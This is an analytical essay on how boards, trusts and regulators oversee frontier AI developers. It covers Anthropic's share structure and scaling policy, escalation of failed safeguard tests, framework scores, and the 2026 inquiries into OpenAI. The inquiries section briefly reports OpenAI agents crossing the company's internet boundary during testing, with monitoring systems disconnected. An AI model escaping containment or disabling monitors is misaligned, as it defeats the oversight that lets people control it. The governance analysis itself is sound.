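### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

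Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of shares. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
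| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

Only the A and N shares carry a claim on the company's profits. The founders' 50.1% of the vote is fixed, so Anthropic can sell more shares to the public without diluting it. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders in a general vote when the founders agree. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree, their votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

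The trust is supposed to have five trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four as of October: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees fill vacancies themselves. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its management. Anthropic could address this by barring trustees from working for it for two years after they leave the trust.

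### How secure the trust's majority is

The trust does not fully control all four of the seats that give it a majority on the seven-seat board. One is a "designated" seat, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees.

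Stock exchanges normally expect a nominating committee to be made up of independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An executive can therefore help block the trust's choice for the board seat that gives the trust its majority.

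Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arithmetic supports this, because if the employees side with the committee, the designated director may be someone the founders prefer, and that director would bring the founders' three directors to four. Employees are a reasonable group to decide, since they understand the technology better than most trustees do. But many of them own stock, and they depend on the executives for their jobs. They also lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

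Vacancies matter too. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive broke ties under the corporate charter then in force, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided the outcome if the board had split evenly over a launch that month. The seat was still empty when the company filed its prospectus. The trust can fix this quickly by appointing someone, and it should treat an empty seat as urgent.

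### Changing or enforcing the trust

For years outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or modify it under terms Anthropic had not published. The company has now published the trust agreement with its prospectus, which answers the complaint about secrecy. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires agreement from several parties. Before the listing, for example, nobody could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent.

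Enforcing the agreement is harder for outside investors. They can sue only if together they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them for a year, and keep them until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The relevant shares exclude the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. Reuters expected the listing to value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. If the relevant shares made up only half of that value, 10% of them would be worth $75 billion.

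By contrast, a shareholder in a listed public benefit corporation needs only $2 million of stock to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. A moderately rich investor can therefore challenge how Anthropic's directors weigh safety, but only a giant fund, or several acting together, could challenge the company for ignoring the trust. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. The trustees' willingness to go to court is important because few others could enforce the agreement for them.

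Under the prospectus, once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. If the trust's share ever disappears, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but the company would lose the outside body that chose directors with that purpose in mind.

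### Choosing directors and stopping a launch

The trust can appoint directors, which gives it influence over Anthropic's long-term direction but does not let the trustees stop a particular model. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but the leaders may disregard the advice.

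Suppose the trustees learn ten days before a launch that a safeguard against biological weapons failed in four of forty attempts. They can ask the chief executive to wait. If he refuses, they can ask the directors they elected to intervene, but those directors owe their duties to the company and need not comply. As a last resort, the trustees can replace directors, but that might take weeks. They would have to find willing candidates, perhaps get them past the nominating committee, and wait for the new board to meet and vote. The power to replace directors is better suited to correcting a board that has been careless for a year than to dealing with one dangerous release.

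The board itself is in a stronger position because ordinary company law allows it to order executives to postpone a launch. But Anthropic lacks a clear rule about when directors should do so. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions.

Anthropic has a board safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who was once Microsoft's chief financial officer. The trust elected both. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry where companies have to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. But neither man has a background in AI, so the committee needs technical advisers as much as OpenAI's does. With two members, it also cannot settle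 a disagreement by majority vote.

Sharma writes that the prospectus describes the committee as helping to oversee model safety and security. That is a weaker role than the one the attorneys general secured for OpenAI's committee. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's staff test each new model for abilities that would help a cyberattacker, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay it, restrict access or withhold it.

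Sharma adds a practical test of whether the company could afford to use its power to stop. He suggests that before a board approves a launch, it ask the chief financial officer to work out the effects of a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the customers who would be waiting. This is a serious question for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, though it also had about $131 billion on hand. Directors who already know the company can survive a delay will find it easier to order one.

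### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

The detailed rules are in Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, centres on Risk Reports. These set out the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against them, and whether the benefits justify the risk that remains. Each goes through the following steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
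2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models.
4. They "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

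For most decisions, directors and trustees receive a briefing after management has decided, so even a prompt report may arrive after the launch. This is weaker than the arrangement the Future of Life Institute described in late 2025, in which the decision went to the board and the trust before the company proceeded.

An exception applies when Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but wants to go ahead because its own models add relatively little. If this reasoning, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis, plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If either does not respond, the company lacks the approval it needs, so the requirement works like an automatic hold. It is also the closest the policy comes to the power that the Wall Street Journal described before the filing,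 when it reported that the trust could block important decisions. Bilanz carried that article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

The exception covers the argument that directors should trust least, since a company can nearly always point to a reckless competitor. But the executives who write the report are also the first to judge how much their case depends on that argument, and one who wants to avoid the vote could describe the comparison with competitors as background. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, describes the rule as covering decisions based partly on marginal risk. The current wording, "major role", leaves more room for dispute. The board could close this gap by requiring its approval whenever a report mentions competitors as a reason to proceed.

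The policy gives the board and the trust different powers:

| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after the decision | Receives it after the decision |
| A report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| A change to the policy | Approves | Gives its views |
| The choice of outside reviewers | Gives its views | Approves |
| A request for an outside review | No general right | May request one at any time |
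| Training plans and test results | No regular briefing specified | Regular briefings |
| Suspected breaches of the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious cases | No stated role |

The trust gained its rights over outside reviews, and its regular briefings, in April 2026. The reviews give the trustees a source of information other than management, but they are slow. The company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and a launch may already have happened by then.

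Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, not with each new model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not clearly require it to send the analysis to directors first. The policy also does not specify how far ahead of a launch the trustees must be told, though they may well hear early because the regular briefings cover training and tests. Anthropic does not have to publish the trustees' advice, so its policy gives outsiders no way to check how much the trustees influenced a decision such as the limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026.

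### How a suspected breach reaches the board

Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches is better than it was in 2024, when reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who told the board about the cases he considered substantial. Staff can now choose between that officer and at least one executive who does not report to him, and they can stay anonymous. The company promises to investigate reports promptly and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

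Suppose the tester works at Anthropic. The policy commits the company to maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, so a safeguard that fails in four of forty attempts might breach the policy. She files a report eight days before the launch. If the investigator confirms the breach and finds a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board. If the investigation takes two weeks, or concludes that the safeguard is still adequate overall, the directors may first read about it in the quarterly update. Anthropic could fix this by sending the board an interim notice whenever someone reports a breach relevant to a launch within the next month. American nuclear suppliers must send a similar notice when an evaluation runs late.

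If a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. The policy has no matching rule for the chief executive, who makes the same decisions jointly with that officer, so an employee who thinks the chief executive accepted too much risk may have to tell somebody who works for him. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases, interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it, which is an awkward combination of jobs.

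Two other provisions partly make up for this. Anthropic must show each final Risk Report, without redactions, to at least 200 employees, so there are many people who could challenge a misleading sentence. About once a year, it must also pay an outside firm to check whether it followed its own procedures. The firm could establish that the board received a report, but would not assess whether the decision in it was wise.

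### What the February 2026 revision removed

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that promise. The company still publishes recommendations for what every developer should do at each level of danger, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

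Its reason is a collective action problem, in which each party would do better if all cooperated but would lose by cooperating alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

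Some conditional promises replaced the old one. They apply mainly to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
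- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

This list does not include the situation Anthropic expects, in which some competitors are close behind and careless. In that case, the company promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Critics doubt that a promise with so many conditions would ever take effect. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, and thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written before the revision, warned that developers who measure their risk against one another's could weaken their standards together. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did, but each expects the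 others to continue. None stops, even though all three would prefer a joint pause. A company that binds itself publicly gives the others some reason to expect restraint, and the revision removed that signal.

Anthropic has a fair point about a long pause. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little, and withdrawing it beforehand is more honest. But competition is a much weaker objection to a hold of a few days, so Anthropic could have dropped the promise of an indefinite pause and kept a short hold that required its board to decide.

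The revision also weakens the channel for reporting breaches, because employees can report noncompliance only if there is a rule to break. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards was a breach of the old policy, but under the new one it may be a judgment that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are entitled to make. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, so the episode also illustrates that any hold a company imposes on itself can be removed with the agreement of the directors it is supposed to help.

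Anthropic calls its safety policy voluntary and deals with California's requirements in separate documents. Breaking the policy therefore does not automatically violate the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are, or are part of, companies with large businesses outside AI. These companies' boards play little part in their safety frameworks. The descriptions below are based on the frameworks as published in 2025.

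Google DeepMind leaves the release decision to internal councils. When a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, the company generally releases it only after the appropriate council accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles an automatic hold on the launch. But the councils are part of management, and the framework gives no role to the directors of Alphabet, the parent company.

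Amazon has the clearest escalation rule of the five. If a test shows that a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, the testers must report it to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before a release. A short amendment would be enough to add a committee of directors to the list of recipients.

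Microsoft's framework requires staff to make a written case for releasing a high-risk model, and executive officers or their delegates decide whether to accept it. By its own terms, the framework is also subject to the company's internal audit and board oversight, but it doesn't specify which findings directors should see. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards, and the directors have no specified role.

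xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, wrote one of the few measurable standards. Its framework of August 2025 set a limit of fewer than one answer in twenty to requests that its models should refuse. A model that gave four harmful answers in forty attempts would fail that test, and nobody could rescue it by calling the safeguard robust. But the framework assigned risks to individual employees and did not provide for telling directors about a failure.

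A parent company's board might not deal with such matters, for practical and legal reasons. Alphabet's directors oversee advertising, video, phones and driverless cars, and could not sensibly review every model. Their legal position also differs from that of Anthropic's directors. Courts expect the closest oversight of risks central to the business, and it is easier to argue that AI safety is central to a company that sells little besides AI. This difference should shrink as AI takes up more of parent companies' spending.

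Stronger boards might not change much at some developers. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, so directors who stopped a launch against a founder's wishes could lose their seats. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so an independent committee there might have more real authority than one at the other three.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the published frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. For each of the 780 scores, it quoted the supporting passages and suggested an improvement, so others can check the reasoning in detail.

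On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine, including all five companies just described, scored 10% or less. Scores on the other governance criteria were also poor. Most companies scored nothing for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and seven of the twelve scored nothing for internal audit. Anthropic scored highest on the risk executive criterion, with 75%, and highest overall, with only 34%, compared with a median of 18%.

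The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, a wider gap than in any other area. This suggests that developers could start improving their governance by adopting one another's practices, without waiting for new science.

The scores grade documents rather than conduct, a limit the researchers acknowledge. A company with a diligent board but a vague framework would score worse than one with an impressive framework that everyone ignored. The study also checks whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. OpenAI received 90% even though its chief executive has the final say on decisions unless the directors step in. Better evidence about OpenAI's committee comes from its chair, who testified that it had formally asked for two delays, which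 no review of documents could have found.

Naver's score also needs to be read with care. Its 2024 framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, which is more authority than most developers give their directors. But a working group of employees first determines which issues to raise with the directors, so the board never rules on a failed test if that group plays it down.

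Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and a new assessment would have to weigh the quarterly updates on suspected breaches and the approval rule for marginal risk against the loss of notice before a decision takes effect. Anthropic's safety and risk committee might not count, because it appears in the prospectus but not in the policy. OpenAI has published a second framework, and the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general gave OpenAI's committee powers that are not in the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

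The table below compares the published arrangements by how binding the directors' role is. It leaves out any board's general power to direct its executives.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | What directors do | Degree of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | A board committee receives briefings and can halt the release | Briefing and veto |
| Anthropic, if its case depends heavily on marginal risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, subject to approval | The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report | Hold until both approve |
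| Anthropic, in other cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust receive the decision and the Risk Report | Briefing |
| Naver | The board or its risk committee, for issues that employees raise | They make the final decision | Directors' decision, but no guarantee that a finding reaches them |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight | Briefing at most |
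| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | No stated role | None |
| Amazon | Senior executives | No stated role | None |
| Meta | A leadership team | No stated role | None |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Management | No stated role | None |

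## Deciding, recording and answering for the outcome

An escalation rule can bring a failed safeguard test to the directors in time for them to act, and an automatic hold can stop the launch while they deliberate. The directors still have to make a sensible decision, check that somebody carries it out, and explain it to people who can penalise the company or remove them from the board.

### From notice to decision

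Suppose the tester's notice reaches the safety committee eight days before the launch, and the committee has five days to answer.

1. On the day the notice arrives, the committee's secretary acknowledges it, gives the tester the date of the decision, and checks that the release team has stopped the launch.
2. Any director who approved the launch, or who would gain from it personally, leaves for the discussion as well as the vote. He can still give evidence.
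3. The committee hears the tester alone, then management alone. Each side gets a few hours to correct the other's facts in writing.
4. An adviser who has not worked on the model reads the raw log and answers a narrow question, such as how much the four harmful answers would help someone without training.
5. Each director writes down a provisional view before the discussion, so that the first speaker does not sway the rest. They then vote on a written proposal, and a tie leaves the hold in place.
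6. The secretary records the decision and the reasons the same day. Anyone who voted against it writes her own paragraph, which the chair cannot edit.
7. The committee sets conditions, each with an owner, a date and a test of whether the owner has met it.
8. Someone who did not make the repair checks that it works.
9. The chair tells the tester what the committee decided and why, and asks whether the record describes her result correctly.

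The second step is hard because most directors of AI companies own shares or have business ties. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras, a chip company, might matter in a safety committee vote to suspend a large training run, but would not in a vote about a chatbot's tone. Committees should therefore judge conflicts decision by decision. They also need named substitutes, since one conflict on a two-member committee like Anthropic's would leave one person deciding alone.

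Lawyers can attend, but the directors should record their reasons in a separate document from any legal advice, to avoid the problem that Regions Bank's redactions caused its directors.

### A sample record

The committee in this invented example has five members. The company planned to launch on March 11.

> **Decision on notice 14.** On March 8 we voted three to one to continue the hold on the launch. The hold began on March 1, when a tester used a wording new to this committee and obtained harmful help with a biological weapon in 4 of 40 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Directors A, B, C and D took part, and Director E left because her company will resell the model. The tester said that a novice could learn the method in an afternoon, and advised against release. Management said that two of the four answers lacked an important step, and asked to launch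 on time and repair the safeguard within a week. It estimated that a two-week delay would cost $30 million. Our adviser read all four answers and thought that three would help substantially. We continued the hold because we cannot take back an answer that somebody has copied, and nobody has yet shown that the repair works. We considered a release to 500 known customers but doubted that staff could monitor them for this method. Director B dissented, thinking that staff could do so by hand, and would have allowed the limited release. The head of safety will check by March 10 whether the model already on sale has the same weakness, and the head of engineering will repair the safeguard by March 15. An outside assessor will then make 300 new attempts by March 18, using this method and close variations, and one harmful answer will fail the test. If anyone misses a date, they must explain why in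 writing within a day, and the hold continues. The chair replied to the tester on March 8, and we will vote again on March 19.

If the repaired safeguard still failed once in 100 attempts, the assessor would have only about a 5% chance of seeing 300 refusals in a row (0.99^300). A clean result would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1% or more, but little evidence against a rate of one in 1,000. For a danger this large, directors might reasonably ask for more attempts.

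The first condition is easy to forget because everyone is thinking about the launch. If the current model has the same weakness, people may already be exploiting it, and holding back the new model won't stop them.

### How follow-up fails

Compare the sample with a minute of a more familiar kind:

> Management gave a presentation on safeguards. Discussion followed. The committee noted that work was continuing.

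A new director reading this a year later would learn that a meeting took place, but not whether the board had heard about the four failures, whether anyone objected, or what was supposed to happen next.

Conditions also fail when no one is responsible for them. If the condition is "The company will strengthen the safeguard," engineers wait for the safety team to define the problem, while the safety team waits for a repair to test. Each condition should have one owner, even if twenty people do the work.

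Extensions are a less obvious danger because each one looks reasonable. Five one-week extensions add up to more than a month, although no director voted for a delay that long. This matters most when the model is already on sale and the public bears the risk of delay. The committee could let the head of safety grant the first extension but decide on the second itself. The request should first state the total delay since the original date. A third extension could automatically trigger restrictions on the model until the owner finishes the work.

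A company may also mark a condition as complete when someone has only written a plan to meet it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, has a more honest way to close them. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to recommendations addressed to it. Investigators can label a recommendation "Closed—Unacceptable Action", which lets them stop pursuing it without recording it as carried out. A safety committee could use the same label for conditions it has given up on.

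### Rehearsals and a yearly count

Twice a year, the secretary could extend the unannounced drill suggested earlier to all nine steps, so that the committee can find faults in the procedure before an emergency. The rehearsal should include setbacks, such as the chair being on a flight, the adviser's account failing to open the test logs, or a conflict of interest leaving too few directors to vote. At least one rehearsal a year should concern a model that staff already use internally.

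The committee should also count what happened to real findings. Suppose it received 20 in a year. Nine changed a plan, the directors overruled seven, the authors withdrew two, and two remain open. That record is neither good nor bad in itself, since the findings that changed nothing may have been mistaken. A year later, the directors should review the seven they overruled. If two of those preceded incidents of the kind the author described, the directors should ask what they misjudged. The committee should also count how many conditions missed their deadlines.

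The board should not turn these figures into targets. If directors had to overrule fewer than five findings a year, they would accept weak objections as they neared the limit, and managers would discourage people from filing objections. But publishing the totals, with the broad type of danger involved, would let outsiders see whether the committee ever changes plans.

### Who can question the decision

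Shareholders can vote against directors or sue on the company's behalf, but founders' votes protect the directors of several AI developers, and such suits usually require proof of bad faith. Controlling bodies can act more easily because they don't have to prove wrongdoing. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the corporation's directors, and Anthropic's trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Each depends heavily on the company it oversees for information.

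State attorneys general can compel a company to hand over documents, so they can examine a particular decision more closely. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also supervise OpenAI's nonprofit under the agreements of October 2025. Regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. The company normally pays the fine, so it affects directors mainly through their reputations and shares.

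Four recent AI laws add to these powers:

| Law | Main duties and penalties | Does it reach the board's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; up to $1 million per violation | Only if the framework gives directors a role |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Only if the framework gives directors a role |
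| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Indirectly, if the auditor has a board procedure to check |
| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can override the result by restricting the model |

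SB 53 comes closest to regulating the decision itself. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes. But the company may leave the decision to its chief executive. If the company committed in its framework to a vote by the safety committee, it would be bound by that commitment but could later remove it. It would then have to publish this material change and its reasons within 30 days.

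Incident reports to the state describe what happened but don't cover how directors responded. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, officials can learn of an incident long before the next board meeting, which is another reason for a 24-hour rule inside the company. In California, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and an official who reads one can ask whether the directors saw the same assessment.

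The Illinois audits could be more useful to a board because an auditor can examine records that the public never sees. If the framework requires the committee to answer a failed test within five days, the auditor can check the records for that answer, but there is little to check if the framework only says that directors "oversee" safety.

The European Commission has the strongest powers over a model. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can take a model off the European market even if the company's directors approved its release unanimously and for good reasons.

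### The inquiries of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in prompted the attorneys general of Iowa and fourteen other states to send Altman a letter on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to preserve records in eleven categories, including any concerns or recommendations about safeguards for model testing. They also asked the company to stop tests that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it could show that it ran them responsibly. This request resembled an automatic hold, but the letter alone could not enforce it. The attorneys general listed several warning signs from press reports, such as monitoring systems that had been disconnected in earlier tests. They did not mention the board or ask what directors knew.

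Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. Alabama Attorney General (2026), which announced it on August 24, blamed the break-in on a "complete lack of oversight". Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines OpenAI to include its board members and the OpenAI Foundation, and demands all documents relating to the break-in, so it covers the safety committee's papers on the subject. OpenAI can withhold legally privileged documents, but it must list their dates, authors and recipients. That list could show Alabama when directors first heard about the agents, even if officials never read the legal advice.

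The subpoena also demands the name of every OpenAI employee who has raised any concern about the safety of model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* contrasts this with the August 3 letter, in which Alabama and the other states asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Investigators need witnesses, but an employee who learns that her name may end up in a government file could hesitate to report the next failed test. Alabama could have asked for the documents with the names removed, then invited the people who wrote them to come forward.

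Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that outside advisers are helping with OpenAI's own review, which the safety committee oversees. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, adds two dates to the known sequence of warnings: agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, and security systems flagged suspicious activity for a second time on July 5. Casar complained that the company had not answered important questions from his first letter, sent on August 10, but a single member of Congress cannot compel it to answer.

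California and Delaware are better placed to find out. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October. By then OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Both offices negotiated the safety committee's power to halt releases, so they have good reason to ask what the committee knew.

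The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, considers whether a practice was unfair or deceptive, not whether directors should have postponed a launch. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, writes that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can use these to compare what a company knew with what it told customers. For example, a committee record of four failures in forty attempts would be hard to reconcile with advertising that called the safeguard robust.

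The FTC's investigation also covers METR, an outside evaluator, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies, which it did not name. As of early December, those demands were the latest known step. None of the steps in these state and federal inquiries is a finding that a company or its directors broke the law.

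(Two other actions against OpenAI concern harm to users. Several states sent it a subpoena in June, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, and a group of attorneys general sued in October over the safety of its chatbot.)

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it also covers board oversight. On December 6 Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the companies would hire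 outside auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Google and Meta could change the most, because their published 2025 frameworks gave directors no stated role. But a board review is only a briefing unless the directors must make a decision at the end of it.

### Personal responsibility in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named people answer for what goes wrong in a bank. It began in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It works in three stages:

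1. Regulators approve people for the most senior jobs before they start. These include the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chairs of the board and its risk committee.
2. Each person has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, which should reveal anything that belongs to nobody.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area. They must show that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

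Ordinary outside directors who hold no chair role do not need this approval, though basic conduct rules apply to them. A similar regime for AI would therefore regulate the chair of a safety committee more strictly than its other members.

Two British banking cases show how personal accountability might apply to executives at an AI company. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, Barclays' chief executive, about £642,000 because he had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. He kept his job, though the bank cut his bonus. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, about £82,000 because he had not made sure the bank had good enough evidence that its supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system. After the move, in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts. A head of safety who accepted an engineer's assurance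 that a safeguard was robust, without good enough evidence, would be in a similar position.

The evidence weakly suggests that the regime improves behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have some reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and nobody could observe how the same banks would have behaved without the regime. Penalties have been rare, which could mean that managers behave better or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome, partly because firms complained about slow approvals.

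There is a good argument for applying a similar system to AI. It would apply to an executive who ignored a failed test even if no shareholder lost money. The map would expose gaps, such as a model in internal use that neither the research team nor the release team is responsible for. A ban could also deter a founder who would hardly notice a fine.

However, the regime depends on a regulator that licenses banks and on decades of rules about running them. AI has no such regulator in the United States and few settled tests, so "reasonable steps" would be hard to define. People might respond by producing defensive paperwork or refusing the job of head of safety. A company could also arrange for a junior executive to take the blame for the chief executive's decision.

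AI companies could adopt the map and the written statements now, without a new law. If legislators later add penalties, they should begin with duties that don't depend on unsettled science, such as delivering findings on time, reporting test results truthfully and not retaliating against whistleblowers.

### A checklist for outsiders

Investors, journalists and officials can use the questions below to judge a board. The second column gives examples of what was public in early December 2026. A missing answer doesn't prove that a board is bad, because publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or identify employees. However, companies could publish most of it in summary form.

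| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings must reach directors, and by when? | Anthropic's rules on suspected breaches of its policy; SB 53's quarterly minimum for employees' reports | Any stricter internal deadlines |
| Does a launch wait if the directors do nothing? | OpenAI's agreement with California; Anthropic's rule on marginal risk | OpenAI's contract with its safety committee |
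| Do directors have conflicts of interest? | Board members and many of their business ties | Who left the room for a particular vote |
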